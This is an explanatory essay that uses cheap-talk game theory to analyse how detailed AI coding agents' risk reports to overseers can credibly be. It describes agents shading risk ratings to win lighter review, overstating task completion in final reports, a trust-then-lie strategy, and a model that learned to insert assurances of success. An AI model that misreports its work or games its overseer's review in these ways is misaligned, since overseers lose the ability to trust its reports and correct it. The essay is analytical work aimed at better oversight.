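# How Much Detail AI Systems Should Report to Their Overseers When Communication Is Strategic

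## What does it mean to choose how detailed an agent's reports should be?

When one party relies on another's report to make a decision, and the two want somewhat different things, the one reporting may gain by slanting the report. Economists call this strategic communication, and they have mostly studied it with human experts, such as an engineer who reports to a manager. AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with tools like a terminal or a file editor, now often play the expert's role. The agent has read the files and run the commands, while the overseer, the person responsible for the work, has mostly read the agent's account of it. The granularity of the agent's reports is how finely they distinguish one situation from another. The overseer can ask for a one-word verdict or a number with two decimals, but this gives them only partial control over granularity.

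The running example is a coding agent that works in a company's code base. The agent rates the risk of each change it submits, and the overseer decides how much review the change gets, from none to a line-by-line reading. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit that works much like this. Each action an agent proposes carries a rating of low, medium, high or unknown risk, and a threshold determines whether the user must approve it first. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a much larger system that has reviewed more than 535,000 code changes. RADAR takes its ratings from separate models rather than from the author of the change, which matters for honesty, but the ratings are still used to decide how much review each change gets.

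### Detail demanded, detail carried, detail used

Suppose the company requires a risk rating from 1 to 10 for each change. In one month the agent submits 100 changes, rating 60 of them 2, 30 of them 5 and 10 of them 8. The overseer merges everything rated 5 or below and reads the rest. The scale has ten levels, but the reports distinguish at most three levels of risk, and the overseer uses only two. Switching to a 100-point scale would add levels to the scale, but might well not change how many the reports distinguish or the overseer uses.

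The number is "at most" three because an agent that picked among 2, 5 and 8 at random would use three labels and convey nothing. How much a report conveys depends on how closely its labels follow the facts.

When asked for numbers, language models use only a fraction of the values available to them. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to state their confidence in their answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most frequent values made up 78 to 92 percent of its responses. In a study of machine translation, *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), two models that could give any number from 0 to 1 gave only multiples of 0.1. For every model that Dai and Wang tested, stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better on a 0–20 scale than on a 0–100 scale, and a 0–5 scale was generally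 worse than either.

The same gap appears in prose reports, which have no fixed scale. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, asked a model identical questions about 37 coding tasks, once with only the agent's reports and once with the full record of the work. It answered 52.0 percent correctly from the reports and 92.7 percent from the record. For much of the missing information, the agent had mentioned the event but given too little detail for a reader to answer a question about it. For example, a report might mention a test with a stand-in program but leave out which two scripts ran and what each one checked. Across 5,851 coding sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, found that the agent's account of its own work mentioned about one action in eleven.

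RADAR accepts a change automatically only if its language-model reviewer gives a confidence of at least 8 out of 10, so the overseer reduces a ten-point rating to a yes-or-no decision. The extra detail still has some value to an overseer who has not settled on a threshold, provided the agent's ratings stay honest when the threshold moves. For example, Meta also computes a continuous risk score, and Adams and colleagues report that the company relaxed its cut-off from the safest 25 percent of changes to the safest 50 percent. A score with only two levels would have fixed the cut-off in advance.

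### A model with one number

A small model lets us calculate the value of detail exactly. Let the state s be how safe a change is, from 0 for the most dangerous to 1 for the safest, so a high risk rating corresponds to s near 0. The agent knows s, but the overseer knows only that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. This is automatically true if s is the change's safety rank among all changes, expressed as a fraction. After reading the report, the overseer picks an action a between 0 and 1, where 0 means the heaviest review and 1 means merging the change without reading it.

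The overseer wants a to equal s and suffers a loss of (a − s)². The agent wants a to equal s + b, where b is its bias, and suffers a loss of (a − s − b)². With b = 0.05, the agent would like every change to pass with slightly less scrutiny than the overseer thinks right. Because the losses are squared, one large miss is worse than several small ones, and the overseer's best action is always the average of the states that the report leaves open.

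Reports in this model are cheap talk, meaning that sending them does not itself lower the agent's payoff, they bind nobody, and the overseer cannot check them when they arrive. The basic version also assumes that the overseer knows b. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018), a survey of this literature, lists such shared knowledge among the standard assumptions. This is a strong assumption for an AI system whose training the overseer may never have seen.

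With no information at all, the overseer's best action is 1/2. The average of (1/2 − s)² over the whole line is 1/12, or about 0.083, and that is the price of ignorance in this model. Now let the agent sort changes into groups. A division of the line into groups is a partition, each group is a cell, and the report gives only the cell. With three equal cells it looks like this, the bottom row showing the overseer's action:

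```
0            1/3            2/3             1
|--- risky ---|-- middling --|---- safe ----|
     1/6            1/2            5/6
```

The agent reports a change with s = 0.60 as "middling", the overseer chooses 0.50, and the squared miss is 0.01. The average squared miss for a cell of width w is w²/12, by the same calculation as for the whole line. With N equal cells, each has width 1/N, so honest reporting leaves the overseer with a loss of 1/(12N²).

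| Equal cells, honestly reported | Overseer's loss | Share of the no-information loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0833 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.0208 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.0093 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.00083 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.0000083 | 0.01% |

Rating states as safe or not safe removes three quarters of the loss. With ten levels, only a hundredth of the loss remains. So in this model, asking for very fine ratings helps little even if the agent is perfectly honest, and needs some other justification, such as a few states where small differences matter a great deal.

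The table assumes honest reports, but a biased agent has reason to misreport. With b = 0.05 and the three cells above, the agent's ideal action at s = 0.60 is 0.65. An honest "middling" leads to an action of 0.50, which is 0.15 from the ideal, while "safe" would lead to 0.83, which is 0.18 away, so the agent also prefers the honest label. At s = 0.64, the ideal is 0.69 and "safe" comes closer. The agent gains by reporting "safe" instead of "middling" for every change with s between about 0.617 and 0.667, so an overseer who knows this should stop treating "safe" as an average of 5/6.

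An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for reporting and one for deciding, from which neither party gains by deviating alone. When b = 0.05, three equal cells are not an equilibrium, though cells of unequal width can be. In this model, full revelation, where the overseer can work out s exactly, is never an equilibrium for an agent with a fixed bias. If the overseer takes exact numbers at face value, an agent at 0.60 reports 0.65. If the overseer then subtracts 0.05 from every number, the agent adds 0.10. Whatever amount the overseer subtracts, the agent adds 0.05 more than that. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission*, the founding paper on the subject, that in equilibrium the agent in effect reveals only which cell of a partition the state is in.

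Babbling is the opposite extreme, an equilibrium in which reports carry no information and the overseer ignores them. It exists for any bias, even b = 0. If the overseer ignores ratings, the agent loses nothing by making them unrelated to safety, and the overseer is right to ignore such ratings. Risk fields in real forms can become uninformative in this way without anyone lying for gain.

### Where a bias could come from

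The bias b stands for the direction in which an agent's training pushes its reports. Using it does not require assuming that AI systems have wishes or that every system has a bias.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that delegation to language models involves private information and diverging goals, two conditions under which economists expect trouble. The case for private information is solid, because an agent has read things in its context window (the limited stretch of text it can work from) that its supervisor has not, and the supervisor sees only part of the agent's reasoning or none of it. Whether their goals diverge depends on what the developers rewarded.

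Rewarding the agent whenever a change merges reinforces whatever makes a merge more likely, including a low risk rating. Rewarding human approval has the same effect if the raters prefer a session that ends with good news and no questions. Customers could also have this effect, more slowly, if they keep the agents whose reports reassure them. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that current rewards may favour correct code and claims that the work is complete, while the faithfulness of a report is harder to measure. They cite a model, trained to simulate software environments, that learned to insert assurances of success into its predicted outputs. Its scores from an automated judge rose without any gain in accuracy.

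The strength of this push depends on the grader. Yang and colleagues also cite a test in which a fixed, persuasive answer with no content about the task won less than 1 percent of comparisons judged by GPT-4. An agent gains little from optimism when the grader checks its report against the record. Developers who punish every incident and ignore delay would instead train an agent that wants more review than the overseer does, which makes b negative in this model.

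### Distortion, error and poor calibration

A misleading report alone is not evidence of bias, because the agent may be mistaken. In one case that Yang and colleagues collected, an agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository. Nothing in the account shows that the agent knew this, and a simple mistake explains it. Error also limits how much detail is worth having. If the agent's best estimate of s is typically off by 0.1, the overseer's loss from that error is about 0.01 whatever reporting scale is used, which is slightly more than the entire loss from honest reporting with three cells.

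Poor calibration is a stable mismatch between an agent's stated confidence and its accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models that Dai and Wang tested, gave a confidence of 100 on 68 percent of questions and was right on 79 percent of those. The cause seems to be habit. In the two models whose word-by-word probabilities they examined, nearly all the probability was on multiples of five when the model chose a number. An overseer can correct for a habit by reading "100" as "about 79". Strategic distortion is harder to correct this way because the agent responds to how the overseer uses its reports, and inflates the number further once the overseer discounts it.

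The overseer can test for that difference by moving the threshold while keeping the change the same. Suppose the overseer announces that only changes rated 3 or below will merge unread. If the agent then gives a 3 to changes identical to those it used to rate 5, it is choosing its ratings to influence the decision. A badly calibrated agent would keep rating them 5.

Without such a test, the direction of the mistakes gives a weaker hint. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, the record failed to support nine final reports, all of which claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. Random mistakes should sometimes make an agent understate its work, so one-sided mistakes suggest the cause isn't purely random, though it could be a fixed habit of optimism rather than a strategy. Studies that start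 from user complaints need even more caution, because users have little reason to challenge an agent for being too modest. In one such study, Yang and colleagues found that overstated success made up 69 percent of the admitted false or unsupported claims they classified.

Omissions are harder to interpret. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that reports covered about the same share of the work whether or not the session later needed human correction. An agent hiding trouble would presumably report less in the sessions that needed correction, so the omissions look more like general brevity. This is an average, though, and a report that leaves out only one line may still leave out something important.

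### What can differ when reports repeat

The model so far has one change, one report and one decision. Real agents report repeatedly, and the term "repetition" covers situations with little in common.

An agent's reports may all concern the same fact, or each may concern a new one. An overseer who asks the agent three times about a single database migration is trying to narrow down one value of s. When an overseer receives 500 ratings of 500 changes, each rating concerns a new s, and the overseer can look for patterns, such as the agent calling 95 percent of its work safe. Valsecchi describes work by Krishna and Morgan on repeated communication about the same fact. In it, the expert and decision maker hold a preliminary exchange that involves chance before the expert sends a last message. That exchange can make both better off than any single report would.

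An overseer may or may not learn the truth afterwards. Meta learns part of it, because engineers later undo some changes and others cause incidents in production. RADAR uses that history. It merges changes from an automated source of AI-written code without human review only if the source has caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and has a low rate of reversals. This history misses some dangerous changes, because one that happens not to break anything looks the same as a safe one. In other work, the overseer never learns the truth, or learns it years too late to affect how anyone treats the agent.

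The overseer may also be unsure of the agent's goals. Valsecchi summarises a 1985 model by Joel Sobel in which the adviser is either a friend or an enemy, and the decision maker does not know which but learns after each round whether the advice was true. Even an enemy then has reason to tell the truth for a while, so that it will be trusted later when it can gain more by lying. If a coding agent's goals are uncertain, a long run of accurate ratings on small changes is therefore weaker evidence about its rating of the next large change than the same record would be from an agent with a known, constant bias.

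## How much detail will a biased agent credibly give in one report?

In the one-number model, when an agent with a constant positive bias b sends one report about one change to an overseer who knows b, the size of b determines how many levels of safety the report can distinguish.

### Why reports must be coarse

Suppose that in some equilibrium two reports lead the overseer to two different actions, u and a higher one, v. The agent prefers whichever is closer to its ideal, s + b, so it switches from u to v where s + b passes their midpoint, at s = (u + v)/2 − b. The agent therefore brings about u only in states at or below that switching point. The overseer's action is the average of the states consistent with the report, so u can't be above the switching point either. This means u ≤ (u + v)/2 − b, which rearranges to v − u ≥ 2b.

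Any two actions the overseer takes in equilibrium are thus at least 2b apart. Exact reporting needs actions arbitrarily close together, so it is impossible over any interval, however short. With b = 0.04, the actions are at least 0.08 apart, so at most 13 fit between 0 and 1, though the true maximum is much lower.

The switching rule also explains why reports take the form of cells. An agent that prefers v to u in one state also prefers it in every safer state, so the states that lead to each action form an interval. Sobel and Crawford proved this for a wide class of preferences and prior beliefs. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

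To find the cells, let t be the boundary between two neighbouring cells. The agent chooses the lower report just below t and the higher one just above it, so it must be indifferent between them at t. The three equal cells with b = 0.05 failed because the agent was not indifferent at their boundaries.

Indifference means that the agent's ideal at the boundary, t + b, is halfway between the two neighbouring actions. If the lower cell has width w and the upper cell has width w′, the overseer's actions are the two midpoints, t − w/2 and t + w′/2. The point halfway between them is t + (w′ − w)/4. Setting this equal to t + b gives

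w′ = w + 4b.

Each cell is 4b wider than the one below it. With N cells, the widths add up to N times the first width plus 4b(1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)), and this total must equal 1. The first width is therefore (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N, which is positive only if 2bN(N − 1) < 1. Solving for N, the largest possible number of cells is

−1/2 + (1/2)√(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number.

### Four cells when the bias is 0.04

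For b = 0.04, the formula gives 3.07, which rounds up to four cells. The first cell has width (1 − 0.96)/4 = 0.01, and each later cell is 0.16 wider than the one before it. The cuts are therefore at 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51.

| States in the cell | Width | Overseer's action | Contribution to the overseer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | under 0.0001 |
| 0.01 to 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.095 | 0.0004 |
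| 0.18 to 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.345 | 0.0030 |
| 0.51 to 1 | 0.49 | 0.755 | 0.0098 |

An agent at the boundary s = 0.18 would like an action of 0.22. The neighbouring actions, 0.095 and 0.345, are both 0.125 away from 0.22, so the agent has no reason to prefer either report.

The overseer's loss is the sum of the last column, 0.0132, compared with 0.0833 for no information. In general it equals

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

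The first term is the loss from N equal cells reported honestly, here 0.0052. The second is the overseer's additional loss because the cells have to be unequal, here 0.0080. So bias hurts the overseer both by limiting the number of cells and by making them unequal.

Reports can be most detailed about the riskiest changes. Admitting that a change is among the riskiest goes against the agent's interest, so the overseer can believe the admission in some detail. The agent is tempted to claim that changes are safe, so such a claim is credible only if it covers a wide category. If an agent with a borderline change claims the safer category, the overseer treats the change like much safer ones and gives it even less review than the agent wants. With b = 0.04, the safest 49 percent of changes share one label, and changes with that label account for about three quarters of the overseer's loss.

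This pattern is fairly convenient for code review, because the overseer gets more detail about dangerous changes. An agent trained to be too cautious reverses it. With b = −0.04, the cuts are at 0.49, 0.82 and 0.99, so one cell contains almost all of the more dangerous half of changes, while the agent separates very safe changes from extremely safe ones.

The maximum number of cells falls quickly as the bias b grows. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) lists maximums of 7, 4, 3 and 2 cells for biases of 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. When b is 1/4 or more, babbling is the only equilibrium. For small biases, the overseer's loss in the most detailed equilibrium is roughly b/3, so halving the bias about halves the loss.

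### What happens when a rule demands ten levels

Suppose a rule now requires a risk rating from 1 to 10, with 10 the most dangerous. The derivation does not depend on the number of available labels, so an overseer who knows that b = 0.04 still takes at most four different actions. The agent can comply by using only four of the ratings. It can also use all ten, for example by choosing at random among 1, 2, 3 and 4 for every change in the safest cell. The records then look more detailed, but the overseer learns nothing more from them. Ten informative levels would require a bias below 1/180, or about 0.0056.

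The extra levels disappear as the agent and the overseer respond to each other. At first the agent rates changes honestly using ten equal cells, and the overseer takes the ratings at face value. The agent then notices that it gains by shading. It moves each boundary down by 0.04, so that only 6 percent of changes get a 10 instead of 10 percent. The overseer works out the new average behind each rating and adjusts the review. The agent's best reply is to shade again, and as this repeats, the share of changes rated 10 falls to 3 percent, then to 0.5 percent, then to zero. Over the same four rounds, the share rated 1 grows from 10 to 22 percent.

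Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) proved in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* that when both parties respect the order of the labels, alternating best replies converge to the equilibrium with the most cells. The result holds in this model and in others that meet a regularity condition. They also showed that an agent biased upwards ends up using only the highest messages, which here are the ratings that claim the most safety. So the agent rates 49 percent of changes as 1, 33 percent as 2, 17 percent as 3 and the remaining 1 percent as 4. It never uses a rating from 5 to 10, and an overseer who saw one would order the heaviest review.

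The overseer's own corrections add to its loss. In the first round, when the agent shades its report and the overseer still takes the ten ratings at face value, the overseer loses about 0.0023, because no misreport is off by more than one level. This is close to the b² = 0.0016 it would lose under delegation, where the agent chooses the action itself. But an overseer who knows the bias and is free to choose the action will correct for it. These corrections and the further shading that follows raise the loss to 0.0132.

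### Which equilibrium should the overseer expect?

A bias of 0.04 allows at most four cells. Equilibria with one, two and three cells also exist, and the one-cell equilibrium is babbling.

| Cells | Cuts | Overseer's loss | Distance from the agent's ideal at s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.0833 | 0.460 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.0224 | 0.170 |
| 3 | 0.173 and 0.507 | 0.0135 | 0.047 |
| 4 | 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51 | 0.0132 | 0.035 |

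Going from three cells to four reduces the loss by only about 2 percent, so the number of cells by itself is a poor measure of a report's value. Going from one cell to two matters far more. The practical worry is therefore whether the parties end up babbling, with only one cell.

Economists usually assume the most detailed equilibrium, partly because both parties prefer it before the agent has seen the change. In the uniform model, the agent's average loss is always the overseer's loss plus b², so more cells reduce both. Sobel (2007), in *Cheap Talk*, states that, more generally, both parties' expected payoffs rise with the number of cells under a regularity condition.

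Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, find this reason weak because the agent reports after it has seen the change, when its preferences among equilibria depend on the state. At s = 0.46, for example, its ideal action is 0.50, which is the action babbling produces, while the four-cell equilibrium gives it 0.345. Other standard ways of choosing among equilibria restrict how the overseer may interpret a message that nobody was expected to send. They rule out nothing here, because messages don't directly affect payoffs and any equilibrium can be rewritten so that the agent uses every message. A stricter test by Joseph Farrell, which lets the agent introduce new messages with believable meanings, rejects too much. In the uniform model, it eliminates every equilibrium whenever there is more than one.

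Chen and colleagues propose a condition called "no incentive to separate". It requires that the agent with the lowest state, here the most dangerous change, does at least as well in equilibrium as it would if the overseer knew the state. At s = 0 the agent's ideal action is 0.04. If the overseer knew the state, it would choose 0, which is 0.04 from the agent's ideal. The last column of the table shows that the equilibria with one, two and three cells all leave this agent further from its ideal than that. Only the four-cell equilibrium meets the condition, and Chen and colleagues prove that, under the regularity condition, only the equilibrium with the most cells meets it in general.

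Under babbling, for example, every change gets the same middling review. An agent with a disastrous change would rather the overseer knew, because it wants only slightly less review than the overseer does. If it can prove that the change is no safer than it claims, for instance with a failing test, it will, and babbling breaks down. Chen and colleagues also show that the condition emerges when there is a small chance that the agent is simply honest and the overseer simply credulous, and when lying carries a small penalty. Their proofs assume that an agent with a safer change never makes a lower claim. Some such restriction is necessary, because without it, they note, any equilibrium can survive a small chance of honesty and credulity in a version with finitely many states, messages and actions.

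The restriction is plausible for risk ratings, since both parties already understand that "high risk" means more danger than "low risk". Gordon and colleagues use it to reach the same selection differently, by repeatedly discarding strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. None of these arguments guarantees that an overseer who has long ignored a risk field will start reading it again.

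### When false reports cost the agent something

In cheap talk the words are arbitrary. The agent could call its four cells red, blue, green and yellow, and the theory would predict the same actions. Cheap talk therefore can't explain why biased reports tend to exaggerate in a recognisable direction, but a cost of lying can. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) mentions three possible origins for such a cost: penalties after random checks, the effort of falsifying records, and a plain aversion to lying. For an AI system, training that punishes false statements might create such a cost, if the training works.

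Let the agent report a number m and suffer an extra loss of k(m − s)², where k measures how much it minds misreporting. Imagine for a moment a scale with no ends, on which the agent inflates every report by the same amount and the overseer subtracts that amount. The overseer then learns s exactly. Claiming slightly more would move the action towards the agent's ideal, which is a gain of 2b per unit of extra exaggeration. It would also increase the cost of lying, by 2k(m − s) per unit. The two balance when the inflation is

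m − s = b/k.

At that level the agent has no reason to inflate more or less. Full revelation is now an equilibrium, even though every report is literally false. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) proves that such equilibria exist for any positive lying cost, as long as the scale has no upper end. If the scale has a lower end, inflation starts at zero there and climbs towards b/k.

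The overseer corrects for inflation, so the agent gains nothing from it, but the agent would be worse off if it stopped inflating while the overseer kept correcting. With b = 0.04 and k = 0.25, b/k is 0.16, so an agent with a change at s = 0.60 reports about 0.76, and the overseer reads this as 0.60. If the agent reported 0.60, whether as an exception or because it is unusually honest, an overseer expecting the usual inflation would read the report as about 0.44 and order more review than either of them wants.

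Risk ratings have a maximum, and the scheme breaks down there. Kartik shows that no equilibrium of the kind he studies reveals every state on a bounded scale, however large the penalty for lying, because an agent with a very safe change runs out of higher numbers to claim. In the equilibria he finds most plausible, the agent inflates its ratings below a cutoff, but the overseer can still recover the exact state. Above the cutoff, the agent reports the maximum. With b = 0.04 and k = 0.25, solving his equations gives a cutoff of about 0.84, so the safest 16 percent of changes all get a perfect score. The overseer's loss is about 0.0003, compared with 0.0132 under cheap talk. With k = 1, the inflation is at most 0.04 and only the safest 5 or 6 percent of changes get the maximum rating.

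Even a modest aversion to lying therefore helps the overseer far more than extra rating levels do. It also makes finer scales useful again, because numbers below the cutoff carry exact information, though the overseer needs to know b/k to undo the inflation.

When k is close to zero, the equilibrium approaches the four cells of cheap talk. The agent gives every change the maximum safety score and uses costless messages to indicate which cell the change falls in. Kartik gives the example of firms that must submit earnings figures, which are costly to manipulate, and can add explanations at no cost. A coding agent that rates every change as safe but varies the wording of its comments would fit this description.

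Credulous readers have a similar effect to lying costs. In an example by Kartik and colleagues, the agent addresses many readers on a scale with no upper end and cares about their average response. Some readers take the number literally, and the agent inflates it by b divided by their share of the audience. With b = 0.04 and a tenth of readers credulous, it inflates by 0.4. The careful readers subtract 0.4 and choose correctly, the credulous ones choose 0.4 too high, and the average response is what the agent wanted. With fewer credulous readers, the agent has to exaggerate more to move the average. A risk score has this kind of mixed audience when it goes both to experienced reviewers and to an automatic filter that uses it without correction.

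AI systems may also be more likely to inflate a number than to report a cell, since the language models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested mostly stated the true value plus their bias.

### How far the result depends on the model

Partition equilibria exist under many priors and preferences, provided the agent's ideal action always exceeds the overseer's by some minimum amount. The rule that cells grow by 4b, the formula for the number of cells and the loss of 0.0132 all require a uniform prior, squared losses and a constant bias. Under other priors, there can be several equilibria with the same number of cells, and more cells are not necessarily better. Measuring s as a safety rank makes the prior uniform, but a bias that was constant on the original scale will then usually vary.

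Whether states can be arbitrarily close together also matters. In an example from Chen and colleagues with three equally likely states, 0, 1/2 and 1, full revelation is an equilibrium if the agent's bias is below 1/4, because claiming the next state up would overshoot what the agent wants. A biased agent may therefore report truthfully whether a test passed, failed or never ran, if those outcomes call for very different actions, while skewing a continuous estimate of risk. Babbling is still an equilibrium in this example.

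A small mistake about b also matters. Suppose the overseer chooses the four actions for b = 0.04, but the agent's bias is really 0.05. Each boundary moves down by 0.01. The lowest one reaches zero, so the agent stops using its most alarming report.

A biased agent that reports on more than one dimension can sometimes be informative however large its bias. Suppose it reports on two changes at once, each with an independent, uniform s, and says only which is safer. The overseer chooses 2/3 for the safer change and 1/3 for the other. The bias raises the agent's ideal equally for both changes, so the agent never gains by swapping the labels, whatever the value of b. The overseer's loss per change falls from 0.0833 to 0.0556, even when the bias is so large that a report on either change alone would be babbling. The economists Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh developed the idea, called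 comparative cheap talk. The comparison loses some of its value if the agent cares more about getting one of the changes merged, for instance because it wrote only that one.

A second expert can help too, but how much depends on the number of dimensions. Valsecchi describes a model by Krishna and Morgan in which two perfectly informed experts report in turn on a single dimension. The experts never reveal everything in this model, but the overseer always gains from hearing both if their biases point in opposite directions. Battaglini showed in 2002 that with several dimensions, two perfectly informed experts can reveal everything, however large their conflict with the overseer. The overseer does this by relying on each expert only where it has no reason to mislead. If one agent wants lighter security review but is neutral about performance, and another has the reverse bias, the overseer can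 ask the first about performance and the second about security.

This works only if the experts' biases point in different directions. Two copies of the same model probably share a bias, so asking both leaves the overseer with no question on which either is neutral. The experts must also see the facts without error. Valsecchi reports a later result by Battaglini (2004) that full revelation is impossible when the experts' observations contain independent noise, however many experts or dimensions there are. The overseer then needs to combine their reports on the same dimension to average out the errors, which means relying on experts where they have a reason to mislead.

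## What can repeated reports on the same fact reveal that one report cannot?

An overseer often has to make several decisions that depend on the same fact. Suppose a coding agent has written a database migration that the company will roll out to its customers in two batches. Before each batch, the agent reports how safe the migration is, and the overseer decides how closely engineers should check it. The migration's safety, s, is the same both times, and the agent knows it from the start.

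Golosov, Skreta and colleagues study this situation in *Dynamic Strategic Information Transmission* (2011 working paper, published in a journal in 2014) by repeating the one-number model for a fixed number of rounds. In each round the agent reports and the overseer acts, and in most of the examples each party's total loss is the sum of its losses from every round. The model assumes that the overseer sees no losses until the last round is over. Otherwise the problem would be trivial, because the overseer could work out s from the damage in the first batch. This assumption fits faults that surface late, such as silent data corruption, much better than faults that crash the first batch.

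Repetition does not have to change anything. In one equilibrium, the agent gives its best one-shot report in the first round and sends uninformative reports afterwards, while the overseer repeats its first action, so the loss per round is the same as with a single report. To improve on this, the agent has to withhold some information in the first round and reveal it later.

### Dividing the intervals again

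With a bias of 1/12, a single report can tell the overseer only whether s is above or below 1/3. Golosov and colleagues find a two-round equilibrium that divides s into three ranges instead of two. In the first round, the agent reports whether s is above or below about 0.25. If it is above, the agent reports in the second round whether s is also above about 0.46. The overseer's total loss over both rounds is 0.052, compared with 0.056 if the overseer relies on the single two-range report in both rounds.

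The final cells have widths of about 0.25, 0.21 and 0.54, so the middle cell is narrower than the lowest one. A single report could not produce this, because each cell would have to be 4b wider than the one below it. The agent at the lower cut wants an action of 0.33. If it reports "below", it gets 0.125 in both rounds. If it reports "above", it gets 0.62 in the first round, which is far too high, and 0.35 in the second, which is close to what it wants. The two sequences are about equally bad for it. With a single report, this agent would choose 0.35 over 0.125, but here it can get 0.35 only after accepting 0.62 in the first round.

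Repeated reports still cannot reveal the fact fully if they only ever divide intervals into smaller intervals. However many rounds there are, in some round a report divides an interval for the last time. After that the overseer repeats the same action until the end, so an agent at the new cut compares two constant actions, just as it would in a single report. Those actions must again be at least 2b apart, which rules out full revelation. By the same argument, if b is so large that a single report conveys nothing, repeated reports of this kind convey nothing either. Golosov and colleagues prove both results and note that the logic carries over to an infinite number of rounds.

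More cells can also leave the overseer worse off. With b = 0.08, a single report allows three cells, and using the same three in both rounds gives the overseer a total loss of 0.0527. Golosov and colleagues construct a two-round equilibrium with four final cells, cut at 0.0056, 0.015 and 0.345, where the total loss is 0.0530. The extra cell separates states between 0.0056 and 0.015 from those just above them, which barely helps the overseer. To create it, the agent has to merge those states with the next cell in the first round, and the widest cell also grows slightly. In the one-shot model, the equilibrium with the most cells is always the best one for both parties. The difference here is tiny, but it shows that this result doesn't carry over to two rounds.

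### Grouping the best and worst cases

Repeated reports can reveal more if the early ones group states that are far apart. Golosov and colleagues illustrate this with a piano teacher who wants parents to spend more on lessons than the child's talent justifies. The teacher first tells the parents of both the most and the least talented pupils that they have "an interesting child". The parents find out only later whether their child is among the most or the least talented.

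The numerical example has b = 0.256, just above 0.25, the point at which a single report stops conveying any information. In the migration example, the agent first reports whether the migration is ordinary or extreme. If it is extreme, the agent gives the direction in a second report.

| State | Overseer's first action | Overseer's second action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.058 | 0.253 | 0.029 |
| 0.058 to 0.982 | 0.520 | 0.520 |
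| 0.982 to 1 | 0.253 | 0.991 |

An agent with one of the safest migrations accepts a heavy review of the first batch (an action of 0.253) in return for almost no review of the second (0.991). An agent whose migration is only fairly safe would also like the 0.991, but not enough to accept the 0.253 first. Once an agent has said "extreme", it has no reason to lie about the direction. Exaggeration is tempting when the next claim up leads to an action slightly higher than the agent wants, but here that action is far too high. An agent at s = 0.05 wants an action of about 0.31, which is much closer to 0.029 than to 0.991.

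At a bias of 0.256, where one report achieves nothing, repeated reports reduce the overseer's total loss from 0.167 to 0.144. However, 0.256 is the largest bias at which this equilibrium exists.

The agent can improve the outcome for both parties by making its second report depend on the overseer's first action. The agent recommends an action of 0.2615 for the extreme group, which now covers states below 0.0642 and above 0.9919. The overseer would prefer 0.140, the average state in that group, but if it refuses the recommendation, the agent's second report will be uninformative. Refusing would reduce the overseer's loss by about 0.015 in the first round and raise it by about 0.092 in the second, so the overseer complies. The total loss is 0.1409.

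### How the whole truth can come out

The same two devices, distant groups and conditional advice, make full revelation possible. The simplest case is an agent that cares only about the current round, for which distant groups alone are enough.

Suppose the agent's bias b is 0.04, meaning it wants an action 0.04 above the true state. In the first round, the agent names a group of states that contains the true one, such as 0.10, 0.40, 0.525 and 0.975. Golosov and colleagues arrange the groups so that each state belongs to exactly one, the members of a group are at least 1/8 apart, and every group has an average of 0.5. The overseer therefore chooses 0.5 whichever group the agent names, and an agent that cares only about this round has no reason to name the wrong one. In the second round, an agent at 0.40 wants an action of 0.44. The overseer chooses 0.40 if the agent tells the truth and 0.525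 if it tells the nearest lie, so the agent does better by telling the truth. This arrangement works for any bias below 1/16, half the smallest gap between states in a group.

Full revelation can still leave the overseer with a larger total loss. The overseer in this example learns nothing useful in the first round and loses 0.0833, the same as with no report. Using the ordinary four-cell report throughout would give a loss of 0.0132 per round. If all rounds count equally, waiting to learn the exact state gives a smaller total loss only when there are at least seven rounds, including the first.

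This arrangement fails if the agent is patient. At s = 0.40, it would name the group that contains 0.44, then claim that s = 0.44, and get its ideal action in every later round. Early actions must therefore differ between groups, so that naming a group that leads to a better action for the agent later also leads to a worse one now.

Golosov and colleagues build such a scheme by cutting the line of states into four intervals. They pair each state in the first interval with one in the third, and each state in the second with one in the fourth, always at least 2b apart. The scheme then runs in phases:

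1. The agent recommends an action, the same one for both members of the pair.
2. After some time it switches to a second recommendation, again common to the pair.
3. It reports the exact state, but only if the overseer has followed all the advice so far. Pairs from the first and third intervals reach this phase earlier than the others.

The recommendations in the first two phases differ from what the overseer would choose given what the reports have revealed. For some pairs the difference is so large that an overseer who recognised the pair at the start would rather give up on learning the truth than obey. The scheme therefore gives each of those pairs the same first recommendation as another pair for which obeying is worthwhile, so the overseer cannot tell the two apart until later.

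The theorem applies when losses are squared and the parties weigh all rounds equally. It requires a bias of at most 1/61, or about 0.016, and some minimum number of rounds. It holds for infinitely many prior beliefs, though the construction does not work for every prior. The agent would have an incentive to play its part for any bias below 1/16. The limit is tighter because the overseer must also expect to gain more from the truth at the end than it loses from the bad early advice.

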